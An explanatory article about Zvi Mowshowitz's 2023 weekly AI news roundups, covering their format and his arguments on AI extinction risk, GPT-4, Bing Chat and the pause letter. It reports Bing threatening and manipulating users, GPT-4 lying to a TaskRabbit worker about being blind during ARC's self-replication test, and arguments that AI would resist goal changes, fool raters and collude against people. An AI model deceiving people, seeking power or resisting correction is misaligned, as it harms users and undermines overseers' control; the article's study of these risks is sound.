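# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundups in 2023

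## What were the weekly AI roundups, and how was each one put together?

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York blogger who has published a weekly digest of artificial intelligence news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, since February 2023. The posts are titled "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, each with a subtitle. In each one he collects what companies, researchers, politicians and other commentators did and said about AI over the past week, and argues with much of it. He wrote 44 of them in 2023, along with longer posts on single subjects. The series still runs, and AI #195 came out in November 2026.

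Most of the AI news in 2023 concerned language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and hold a conversation. The best known was OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Alignment and existential risk also come up throughout the series. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Existential risk here means the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes the future out of human control. Mowshowitz takes that risk very seriously, and a typical issue discusses it after advice on getting better answers from a chatbot.

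*Zvi Mowshowitz*, an entry in a wiki compiled from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He was not an AI researcher. In a passage preserved there, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, lists him first among the bloggers who contradicted official experts during the pandemic and turned out to be right, though Alexander grants that selection bias could explain some of this. Mowshowitz's weekly Covid posts were the model for the AI roundups. In *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz (2023) recounts that he first wrote publicly about the virus on March 2, 2020, and on April 17 published what became the first weekly post, though he had not planned a series.

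Mowshowitz told JD-P (2023), an AI researcher who recorded a long conversation with him that November, that his interest in AI went back to about 2009. In *AI #1*, he listed five recent posts on the subject, including an account of users getting around ChatGPT's restrictions on its first day, a review of the film *Megan*, and a long response to "AGI Ruin", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on why advanced AI would probably be lethal. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot began insulting and threatening some of its users. Mowshowitz put a picture of his many open browser tabs about it at the top of *AI #1* as his reason for writing the post.

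### The rules of the first issue

AI #1 starts with a list of what readers should and should not expect. Mowshowitz wanted the roundup to make sense to people who did not know LessWrong, the online forum that had hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. He would leave out most things that had not come to light in the past week, most technical material (partly because he was "not so up to speed" on it), and proposals for making AI safe unless they related directly to the week's events. He called himself an amateur and warned that because he wrote fast, people who knew more would have little chance to correct him before he published.

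He broke the rule about technical material almost at once. To explain Bing's behavior, he reproduced in full a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on how Microsoft had probably trained the chatbot. The comment is dense with machine-learning jargon that a newcomer would have struggled to follow, but the passage is a fair sample of how he worked. He said Gwern was better suited to the question than he was, pointed to competing guesses from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and put most of his probability on Gwern's account. That account included the claim that Bing ran on OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4, which proved correct within a month.

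### How an issue came together

Mowshowitz started by reading, which by November took up all the time he could manage, as he told JD-P. He sorted what he found under headings, many of which he reused from week to week. Under each heading he linked to or quoted items, often Twitter posts, and responded to each in anything from a line to several paragraphs. He often quoted other people's replies too, so a section could read like a panel discussion he was chairing. He put a table of contents near the top, with a short remark on each section, and ended with a section of jokes.

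Mowshowitz writes on his current About page that he fixes obvious typos in quotations, shortens them, and turns prose into numbered lists, usually without marking the change. He tells readers to check the original where it matters. He also says that he cannot fully check everything at the speed he works and that corrections after posting are common. For example, the Substack version of the first issue, *AI #1*, includes a note that a text Bing had refused to translate "from Russian" was in Ukrainian. His WordPress copy still has the error.

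*AI #4*, from March 2023, had the most elaborate structure of the roundups. Mowshowitz wrote it the week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and divided it into 33 sections. Three were introductory: a list of the week's main events, a table of contents, and an executive summary in which he told readers which parts were worth their time. He added that there was "no shame in skipping around".

| Sections | Subject | His advice |
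|---|---|---|
| 4 | The GPT-4 announcement, apart from safety | Read it, unless the announcement is already familiar |
| 5–8 | GPT-4's safety testing | None given |
| 9–11 | AI in Microsoft's and Google's office software, and who would profit | Read at least 9 |
| 12–15 | What GPT-4 could and could not do | 12 and 14 are the most informative |
| 16–23 | Other news, including jobs, fake content, images and practical uses | Glance at 22, the catch-all |
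| 24–32 | Extinction risk, alignment plans, regulation | 25 for the alignment plans, 29 for regulation |
| 33 | Jokes | He likes them, but he chose them |

The roundups generally move from products to existential risk, but the order was not fixed. GPT-4 was the main story one week, so that roundup covered its safety testing alongside its launch, before the office software.

His discussion of GPT-4's exam results is one example of how he covered a news item. GPT-4 did well on most of the tests American high school students take for college credit, but poorly on English literature. Mowshowitz suspected that the literature test was at fault for rewarding obedience to arbitrary classroom rules, and he predicted that the right instructions would get the model a good grade. He linked to a prediction market on the question, where people could bet against him. He also included the opposing view of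 an acquaintance, Michael Vassar, who thought the low score reflected a real weakness in the model's creativity, and he didn't try to settle the disagreement.

### Mundane utility and jobs

"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for the practical usefulness of present AI systems. In the February section of that name, he considered whether chat would replace the search box. He liked that a chatbot could build on earlier questions, but thought conversation was a slow way to deliver many kinds of information. He worried most about false answers, and cited a check that found errors in 7 of Bing's 15 replies about recent news. The person who did the check wanted Microsoft to hire hundreds of fact-checkers to approve answers in advance. Mowshowitz replied that this was incompatible with how language models work, because they store a compressed version of their training text and reconstruct an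 answer from it on request.

By the fall, the roundups had one heading for language models offering mundane utility and another for language models failing to offer it. Some entries were minor, such as a remark in *AI #33*, in October, by the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose husband used to make up bedtime stories for her and now had ChatGPT do it. In the same section, Mowshowitz agreed with Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests AI tools, that people had not yet found most of the uses for existing systems.

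*AI #41*, in December, reported something closer to an experiment. A Twitter user had asked ChatGPT for a piece of code while promising no tip, a $20 tip or a $200 tip, and had found that the promise of money made the answers longer. The test covered only five answers per prompt and measured only their length, so it was weak evidence that the answers got better. Mowshowitz was more interested in the ethics. He quoted Yudkowsky's view that people should keep their promises to anything that can converse with them, then a counterargument from Jessica Taylor, and remarked that none of it seemed likely to end well.

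He got little out of these tools himself. In March he discussed GPT-4 on the podcast ChinaTalk. In the recording, which The Cognitive Revolution released as *GPT4*, he said that ChatGPT had "basically just failed" whenever he tried to use it for the blog, except as a better kind of search. He compared it to an assistant whose work takes longer to check than to do. Nine months later, in AI #41, he was still not using ChatGPT much, which he found puzzling given his job.

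Mowshowitz covered employment under the heading "They Took Our Jobs", which appeared in the first issue and, with some brief speculation, in AI #4. The heading was missing from AI #41 but returned in AI #45, the first issue of January 2024. In that issue, he discussed Yudkowsky's complaint that people who used to dismiss job losses because AI revenue could compensate the losers had produced no compensation. Mowshowitz thought none would come, because societies almost never compensate the people whom a new technology hurts, even when they could easily afford to. The next item covered anime fans' reactions to AI replacing translators. Some were angry, while others welcomed the change because they believed the translators had been slipping their own politics into the scripts.

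Mowshowitz put productivity gains among the forecasts in that issue. One commentator estimated that 10 to 15 percent of European bank employees worked on regulatory compliance, and expected AI to raise productivity at many banks by 10 to 20 percent within one to three years. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that AI would speed up compliance work, as long as governments allowed it.

Keeping all this separate from extinction let him hold two opinions that many people treated as incompatible. In AI #41 he wrote that ChatGPT had made life better in practical terms, but that this did not mean the improvement would continue. The first opinion was about existing products, and the second was about systems nobody had built yet. He complained in the first issue that "AI safety" had come to mean stopping a chatbot from saying something racist, so he used "AI NotKillEveryoneism" for the work of preventing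 AI from killing everyone. The two subjects sometimes overlapped. In the February section on mundane utility he said he had some fairly simple ideas for reducing chatbots' false answers, but he declined to share them because publishing good ideas would speed up AI and publishing bad ones would be pointless.

### The series by December

The schedule and format of the posts became more consistent over the year. AI #4 came out on a Tuesday, but by December the usual day was Thursday. The number of sections fell to 23 in AI #41 and 20 in AI #45, and a short introduction replaced the executive summary. New regular headings covered regulation ("The Quest for Sane Regulation"), podcasts and interviews, new ways of arguing about AI, people who were worried about AI killing everyone, and people who were not.

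The posts stayed long even with fewer sections, and Mowshowitz admitted in AI #41 that he was not cutting material fast enough to keep pace with events. His main remedy was to publish companion posts, separate articles on single subjects, alongside the numbered series. In March, GPT-4 had taken up much of an ordinary issue. When Google announced Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, in the first week of December, Mowshowitz covered it in a separate post on the same day as AI #41. That week he also published companion posts on the "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, and on AI companies' safety commitments, and told readers they could skip both.

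*AI #41* itself gave only the essentials on Gemini: Google was releasing the middling version, Gemini Pro, and the one that might rival GPT-4 was not yet available. In late August, in *AI #27*, Mowshowitz had expected Google to release Gemini before the end of the year and expected it to be better than GPT-4. He was right about the date, but the quality could not yet be judged. The rest of *AI #41* covered reports that Amazon's new chatbot was leaking confidential data, a new alliance of companies promoting open-source AI, Donald Trump's promise to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, and the aftermath of the leadership crisis at OpenAI. The OpenAI story also had a companion post, dated December 12 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

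The last issue of 2023 was AI #44, "Copyright Confrontation", which GreaterWrong lists as a 43-minute read dated December 28. Its title referred to the lawsuit that The New York Times had just filed against OpenAI and Microsoft. A week later, the legal arguments had become too long for the roundup, so Mowshowitz moved them into a separate post, *Copyright Confrontation #1*, where he called the section in AI #44 a "virtual #0".

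### Where people read it

Mowshowitz published on Substack, which he treated as the primary version, and posted full copies on WordPress and LessWrong. The Nonlinear Library, a text-to-speech podcast, turned some of his LessWrong posts into audio, including *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*. Everything is free, and paying subscribers get nothing extra. He asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money.

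On LessWrong, AI #44 has 54 points and 13 comments. It scored higher than most of the posts around it but far lower than that week's most popular posts, one of which has 176 points. Mowshowitz's companion post on OpenAI, from December 12, has 77. These scores are a poor measure of the size of his audience, since people who read him on Substack or WordPress had no reason to vote on LessWrong.

Podcast invitations are better evidence that the posts spread. ChinaTalk invited Mowshowitz within a month of the first issue. In the spring, the Futurati Podcast recorded *Should we halt progress in AI?* with him because its host had read his analysis of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In July, Nathan Labenz, who had appeared with him on ChinaTalk, devoted a full episode of The Cognitive Revolution to him, *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* (2023). Labenz described him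 as an "information hyperprocessor" whose summaries helped educated people keep up.

In his welcome post, Mowshowitz concedes that his writing is dense and can be intimidating, and he advises new subscribers to pick the parts that interest them. In a grateful comment on the post, a reader who had followed him since the early Covid posts called the AI roundups "massive" and had given up on reading every one.

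## Why did Mowshowitz think AI might kill everyone, and how did he read the year's new systems?

Mowshowitz came to the subject through the "Foom" debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which he told Labenz in *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* was how he discovered the circle of writers around LessWrong. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it, perhaps within days. Yudkowsky thought this likely, Hanson disagreed, and Mowshowitz was closer to Yudkowsky. He included a short version of the case in his first roundup, in February 2023.

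### The argument in the first issue

The case appears in *AI #1* as a list titled "Basics of AI Wiping Out All Value in the Universe, Take 1". Mowshowitz used "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, for any AI capable enough to transform the world. These are the main steps:

1. AGI is physically possible, and it could arrive soon.
2. An AGI of any design can have any goal. This is the "orthogonality thesis", and it implies that a system would not become kind just by becoming intelligent.
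3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, stops people from changing its goal, and gains resources and power. A capable system that plans ahead will therefore try to do all of these. The name for this is "instrumental convergence".
4. By default, such a system takes control of everything and kills everyone along the way.
5. Building an AGI that would not do this is extremely difficult, and most people who think they have a plan for it are wrong.
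6. The plan has to work the first time, because people could not stop an AGI that had gone wrong.
7. The faster AI advances, and the more groups race to build it, the likelier it is that one of them fails.

Mowshowitz mostly asserted these claims. He said that he lacked the space and the skill to justify them fully, and he sent readers to introductions by other people. He stated the orthogonality thesis in one line. To argue that alignment is difficult, he compared it to rocketry. He said that someone who does not know how to aim for the moon will certainly miss it, and that safe AIs occupy "a space of measure zero" among the possible ones, which in mathematics means that a random pick would have no chance of finding one. But developers train a system on human writing and then keep adjusting it, rather than picking at random, so the analogy does not show how close they can get to a safe AI.

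Mowshowitz had a better argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of adjusting models. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training gradually changes the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Mowshowitz pointed out that this rewards answers that look good to the raters, but does much less to make the system's inner workings what its developers want. He expected a sufficiently intelligent system to learn to fool the raters.

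Mowshowitz argued that there would be no second chance. He wrote that, to a misaligned AGI, people would be like ants moving in slow motion. The investor Balaji Srinivasan had suggested that several AGIs would keep each other in check. Mowshowitz replied that the first would have a huge head start, that there was no reason to expect the others to match it, and that they might cooperate with each other against people. Even if the AGIs did keep each other in check, he argued, people would be living among rival empires in an arms race, with no say in any of them.

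Mowshowitz used the image of a "poisoned banana" to describe a mistake he saw in Srinivasan's argument and in much of the industry. A group of monkeys fights over who will get a banana, and none of them addresses the fact that it is poisoned. He thought companies and countries were likewise worrying about who would build AGI first, when it would kill the winner along with everyone else. His main example was Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Mowshowitz put that decision on his short list of the worst things anyone had ever done, because it turned one leading developer into two competing ones. Of the steps in his argument, he had the most evidence for this race, since Microsoft and Google were by then visibly rushing out chatbots to beat each other. But the comparison only works for someone who already accepts that AGI would be deadly, and that claim depends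 on the steps he did not argue for.

Mowshowitz was less certain of doom than the list suggests. In a March 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he wrote that people were "on schedule" to die if development continued, but he put the probability below 99 percent, without giving an exact figure.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, called Marvin von Hagen a potential threat after he posted its confidential rules on Twitter, and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. When another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user."

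In the best-known conversation, a reporter from The New York Times asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", a Jungian term. It produced a list of destructive acts, which then vanished from the screen. Later it declared its love for the reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was unhappy. Mowshowitz noticed that the reporter had used the friendly manner reporters use to get people talking. He was delighted that the chatbot, when pressed for the names of Microsoft employees, supplied Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee.

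Gwern, whose long comment Mowshowitz reproduced, thought Bing behaved so differently from ChatGPT because Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and skipped RLHF. OpenAI had spent years collecting human ratings and had little reason to share them. Microsoft had only about two and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and wanted to launch before Google. Fine-tuning was quicker, and here meant some further training on sample conversations. This shows a model what a dialogue looks like but does not penalize it for bad behavior, so it can still imitate any kind of person who writes on the internet. It would stay friendly in a friendly conversation but get worse and worse in a hostile one. Gwern also noted that Bing fell into repetition, as models without RLHF often do, and that Microsoft's most detailed account of the training did not mention RLHF.

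John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to treating Bing's threats as misalignment. A language model can produce the sentence "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without anything inside it modeling the user or planning a murder. Wentworth would have counted text as misalignment if it caused someone real harm, or if the system had shaped it to do so. Most of Bing's outbursts sounded menacing but hurt nobody.

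Mowshowitz accepted both points but corrected Gwern on one detail. Gwern had cited research by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that larger models seek power more. Mowshowitz read it as showing that they more often *express* a wish for power, which he considered very different from pursuing it. He thought Bing itself was mostly harmless. But it bothered him that a large company had released a system it did not understand because a competitor was about to release one too, and had done so when the stakes were low.

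For that reason he wondered if the episode might even help. He had worried that AI would seem to work well until it became too powerful to stop, but this failure was frightening and Microsoft could still contain it by limiting users to five messages per chat and fifty per day. He also thought it might set a bad precedent, since companies might learn from the publicity that reckless releases get attention, and he did not settle on either view.

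Gwern was right about GPT-4, but the explanation Gwern gave depends mostly on the claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF. That claim is still a guess, because Microsoft never published a full account of the training.

### GPT-4 and the ARC test

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document about the model's risks and what the company had done to reduce them. Mowshowitz went through it almost section by section in *AI #4*. He was pleased that OpenAI had consulted more than 50 experts and had asked forecasters whether the release would speed up a dangerous race. OpenAI published the forecasters' prediction that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce this risk, but released the model anyway.

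A chart in OpenAI's announcement worried him more. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70 percent chance are right about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 was very well calibrated before RLHF and much worse afterwards. Mowshowitz thought the new errors resembled the way people lump probabilities into a few rough categories, such as "unlikely" and "50/50". He regretted the loss, because a calibrated model could have color-coded each claim by how much to trust it. He also reasoned that if human feedback had passed on this human error, it had probably passed on others. He proposed giving the model the standard tests for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy before and after RLHF, and predicted that the biases would get stronger. The chart showed that the industry's main alignment method had unintended side effects, though it could not confirm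 his prediction.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran the test Mowshowitz cared about most, which examined whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC found it ineffective at this.

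In an exchange that became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, if it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Mowshowitz wanted to know how often this would work, and suggested sending out 30 such requests to see how many workers asked any questions.

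OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources unaided. Mowshowitz was appalled by the word. He compared it to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere, and asked for at least "almost certainly". He had other complaints about the test:

- It came too early. OpenAI improved the model afterwards, including its problem-solving and the amount of text it could handle at once, and ARC never tested the final version.
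- It was too small. ARC could not fine-tune the model, although Mowshowitz was sure that someone would eventually fine-tune GPT-4 to seek power.
- If the model had been dangerous, it would also have been too late. This was Wentworth's point. Developers were giving models some internet access during training, so a dangerous one could do harm before anybody tested it. Wentworth wanted them to stop at a model that could *almost* survive on its own.

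Even so, Mowshowitz was "very pleased" with it. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes of ARC both described the work as practice, and he agreed that it was meant to get companies used to letting outsiders check their models while a mistake would still do little harm. Barnes's team later became the nonprofit METR, and the habit did spread. By late 2026, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access there, and OpenAI had described agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

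### AutoGPT

Mowshowitz warned in AI #4 that many people would copy ARC's loop with better tools, out of curiosity or to make money. By April they were doing it in public. AutoGPT, a free program, had GPT-4 break a user's goal into steps. It carried out each step using the web and the user's files, then fed the result back to GPT-4 to choose the next one. Unlike a chatbot, it could keep going without waiting for a person after each answer.

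It seldom got far. It lost track of what it had already done and repeated steps, and one early mistake could spoil everything that followed. Mowshowitz saw an advantage in this, because he thought people would build agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) sooner or later, and he preferred that they discover the problems while using GPT-4 rather than something much stronger.

AutoGPT also weakened a common argument against worrying, that language models only answer questions and have no goals of their own. Mowshowitz had already replied in March that even if someone could design a powerful AI that was not an agent, people were building tools to turn GPT into one.

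### Cowen on uncertainty

Cowen shared Mowshowitz's enthusiasm for economic growth and his dislike of most regulation, but disagreed with him about AI risk. Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. No one who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. Cowen considered every particular story about AI improbable, including the one where it kills everyone, so he recommended "radical agnosticism".

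He also thought intelligent people became so frightened because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how all the parts of a good future would fit together. The longer people talk about the future, he argued, the gloomier they get. Finally, he denied that stopping AI development was an option, since the calm of recent decades was ending anyway and China might develop advanced AI first if Americans waited.

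Mowshowitz answered almost line by line. He agreed about the printing press, and even about GPT-4. But he thought that an intelligence greater than our own was different in kind from a tool, and that broad predictions about it were possible. Someone who watched the first humans use fire could have guessed that they would spread across the Earth at the expense of other animals. He predicted, just as broadly, that something smarter and faster than people would end up in control if it could copy itself and somebody had given it a goal. This version is stronger than the list in AI #1 because it does not depend on AI improving itself or on any one route to disaster.

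Mowshowitz was less convincing when he used agnosticism to argue against Cowen. He reasoned that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value, so someone with no idea what the future holds should expect it to be bad. That treats every arrangement as equally likely, which is as arbitrary as Cowen's habit of treating every story about the future as equally remote, because ignorance alone can't establish how likely anything is.

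In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander wrote that Cowen had gone from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine", a general mistake he named the safe uncertainty fallacy. Alexander himself put the risk at 33 percent, which shows that a person can be very uncertain and still take the risk seriously.

Mowshowitz allowed that Cowen might be right about China. If an American AGI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one had a 75 percent chance, he reasoned, building it first could be the least bad choice. He stressed that he did not endorse these numbers. He also wanted people who favored racing to admit that, in this scenario, the 50 percent risk would still be there.

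Cowen later shifted to questions of persuasion, which did not address Mowshowitz's argument. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with many eminent signatories. Cowen asked why the organizers had not signed up car dealers in Republican states, who have real influence over politicians.

### Hanson on the fear of future minds

In Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1 percent, but he expected machines to eventually replace biological humans and to have very different values. He thought much of the fear of AI was really a fear of the future. Culture has always changed, he argued, and our ancestors would have found many of our values repugnant. He regarded the machines as our descendants, and thought people recoiled from them partly out of prejudice against metal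 minds.

Mowshowitz answered that Hanson was describing human extinction. He granted that someone could be content with a universe of strange and complex minds and no people, but said he was not. He also doubted that Hanson would get even that, because the machines that won might fill the universe with something simple and pointless.

Hanson replied that holding back would be worse, since a civilization that prevents its descendants from changing gives up most of what it could become. By this point the two men agreed about much of what might happen but disagreed about whether to mind it. Mowshowitz had no argument that could make Hanson mind, though most people would probably react as Mowshowitz did.

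### Andreessen and the dial of progress

On June 6, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, on the firm's website. He wanted people to stop "freaking out", according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023). He called AI possibly the best thing civilization had ever created and its spread a moral obligation. The hardest part to answer was his questions for people who predicted extinction. He asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

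Mowshowitz thought that Andreessen and Cowen were making arguments that were "bizarrely poor" for such intelligent people. He proposed that they did so because they saw society as having a single dial of progress. Turning it up produces more houses, power plants, medicines and AI, and turning it down blocks them all. Someone who believes this, he argued, will hear any warning about AI, however narrow, as a call to turn the dial down, and will oppose it with whatever arguments are available. His evidence included a March 2020 exchange in which Hanson suggested letting small groups infect themselves with Covid under controlled conditions, and Cowen replied that the public could receive only very blunt messages.

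He believed about half of this theory. He wrote that if he had the dial, he would turn it all the way up, even with AI attached and even though that might get everyone killed. He thought a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI. But he wanted the other side to stop using bad arguments, and he offered them a trade in which people worried about extinction could campaign harder for housing and energy, and could ask for heavy spending on safety instead of a slowdown. He liked AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers match every dollar they spend on making AI more capable with a dollar on keeping it from killing people.

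One reader objected that the dial had not existed even during Covid. The reader argued that officials could have said masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first, but instead said masks did not work. In the reader's view, this made the public debate crude, and officials then blamed the public for it.

The theory also did not answer Andreessen's questions. Mowshowitz had the start of an answer in the ARC test, which examined a definite question about a particular model and got a negative result. Tests like that can show when a system is becoming dangerous, but not whether a much more capable one would kill everyone. If Mowshowitz was right that there would be no second chance, nobody could safely run an experiment to settle that question.

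## What did Mowshowitz want governments and AI companies to do?

In February 2023 Mowshowitz had little to propose. He wrote in *AI #1* that there was no known viable plan, and no company to join, charity to fund or candidate to support that would solve the problem. His main advice was to stop making the problem worse. He asked people not to work on making AI more capable, and to offer attractive alternatives to those who already did. He thought most people who believed they were making AI safer were fooling themselves, because their work brought more money and excitement into the field. He did favor research into how existing models work inside, and he hoped investors would punish companies for reckless releases.

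Mowshowitz expected any regulations that passed to miss the real issues, and pointed out that he used the word "regulation" nowhere else in the post. By the end of March he was defending a public call to halt the training of the largest models.

### The pause letter

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

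In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz said he was happy that the letter existed, though he did not expect the pause to happen. He thought six months would change little by itself, because labs could keep gathering data and improving GPT-4, then train a better GPT-5 later. He told The Futurati Podcast that a pause would delay GPT-5 by less than six months and that China was too far behind to catch up in that time. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause would have delayed the company even less.

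He valued the letter because it might get the labs used to cooperating. At most four organizations could train anything stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination was often doubt that others would join in, so a small agreement would make a larger one easier. He preferred to start too early because he thought that waiting for the right time would mean starting too late.

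Mowshowitz also thought the letter was right to target the training of large models. Training a large model is slow and expensive, and it takes specialized chips, expertise and good data, so a government or a group of companies could realistically limit it. Every later step is much easier for a rogue group. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Meta's Llama, whose weights had leaked. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Most of his later policy judgments rest on this argument that training is the only stage where control is practical.

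Mowshowitz worried most about the letter's demand that developers build powerful systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive". He compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration treats new products, and thought it came close to a ban. He would instead have asked for certainty that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and for public risk assessments before release. That standard is narrower, but it might stop much the same systems, since he had argued that nobody could contain a misaligned AGI.

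He accepted several objections to the letter, at least in part:

- Regulation rarely works as intended, although it is good at slowing things down.
- A lasting ban enforced by governments could be dystopian and could protect the companies already in the lead. He replied that the six-month pause was meant to be voluntary.
- Computing power would keep growing during a long pause, so AI could leap ahead dangerously when training resumed. He thought six months was too short for this to matter much.
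- The letter mixed job losses and propaganda with the loss of human control, and these problems need different responses.
- People who thought AGI was far away, or that language models would not lead to it, had no good reason to sign.

He had less patience with complaints that the letter had the wrong signatories or lacked detail. Cowen wanted an account of the political economy and of how long everything would take. Mowshowitz compared this demand to refusing a ceasefire until both sides had settled their future trade agreements. He also called it "simply false" that companies could not legally agree to a pause, a claim he had heard at a gathering. He dismissed that claim too quickly. By November, in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he was complaining that antitrust rules explicitly prohibit companies from agreeing to proceed safely instead of racing.

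Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety theory, did not sign. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories whether they would also have paused the printing press, why they had chosen six months, and how they would ever know it was safe to resume. He also asked how people who had been calling GPT a fraud could now call it a threat to humanity. Aaronson thought Yudkowsky, at least, had consistent answers. But he saw too many gaps in the story leading from training GPT-5 to his children's deaths, and could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world. He added that one major tragedy caused by an AI model might change his mind.

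Mowshowitz's answer about the printing press was much like his answer to Cowen. He thought a six-week pause would accomplish nothing and nobody would agree to a six-year one. Before resuming, he would want robust checks that a model was nowhere near dangerous and posed "acceptably little" existential risk, a looser standard than the certainty he had asked for earlier in the same post. He did not say what the checks would be. No lab paused, and Aaronson's question stayed open until companies began to propose answers in the fall.

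### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In TIME, he argued that continuing on the present course would kill everyone, and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track the specialized chips, allow no exceptions, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wrote that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* summarized that sentence bluntly but recognizably. Other critics claimed that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes, which he had not proposed.

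Mowshowitz thought that if Yudkowsky was right about the danger, this was the only sane proposal anybody had made. He shared most of the concerns but was less certain, mainly because he thought dangerous systems might prove harder to build than people expected. He still strongly favored international limits on the size of training runs. But he did not think they were humanity's only real chance, so he was not sure pushing for them was the best use of his efforts, and there was more he would refuse to sacrifice for them. He was also more hopeful than most people he talked to about a deal with China, because he believed one would serve the Chinese government's interests.

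Much of the argument online was about whether the article called for violence. Mowshowitz replied that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force. He reasoned that police are prepared to shoot bank robbers to deter robbery, and a threat to bomb a data center is likewise meant to deter anyone from building it. He argued that a "call for violence" ordinarily means urging unlawful attacks or the start of a war. He opposed violence by private individuals, as he had in *AI #1*, and was confident that Yudkowsky did too.

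The distinction rebuts the accusation that Yudkowsky was encouraging terrorism, but it is weaker for a country that never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky later confirmed that he would be willing to strike such a country's data center, even if the country had nuclear weapons. The country would regard that as an act of war. Mowshowitz thought that powerful nations could reasonably enforce a rule meant to protect the human race, as an absolute last resort. He also believed that they would be unlikely to have to bomb anything and could avoid a "dystopian nightmare" of surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with his post on the pause letter, where he had said he had no idea how to avoid such nightmares.

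Mowshowitz would have kept the demand for an international agreement in Yudkowsky's article but dropped the two sentences that critics quoted most. Yudkowsky also felt obliged to answer every hypothetical question he was asked on Twitter, and Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise. Still, a reporter had raised the article at a White House press briefing, and Mowshowitz admitted that it was hard to tell how much of this success was due to its bluntness.

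### Warnings in May, promises in July

Mowshowitz had praised the pause letter for getting people to say openly what they believed. On May 1, Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mowshowitz put Hinton's name in the title of that week's roundup.

On May 16, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. This was close to the control over training that Mowshowitz wanted. But Senator Richard Blumenthal brought up Altman's old warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Like the pause letter, the exchange blurred the threat to humanity's existence with the threat to jobs.

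The Center for AI Safety's statement, published two weeks later, kept them separate. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Mowshowitz titled his roundup "A Very Good Sentence", but the statement was only one sentence long and proposed no specific action.

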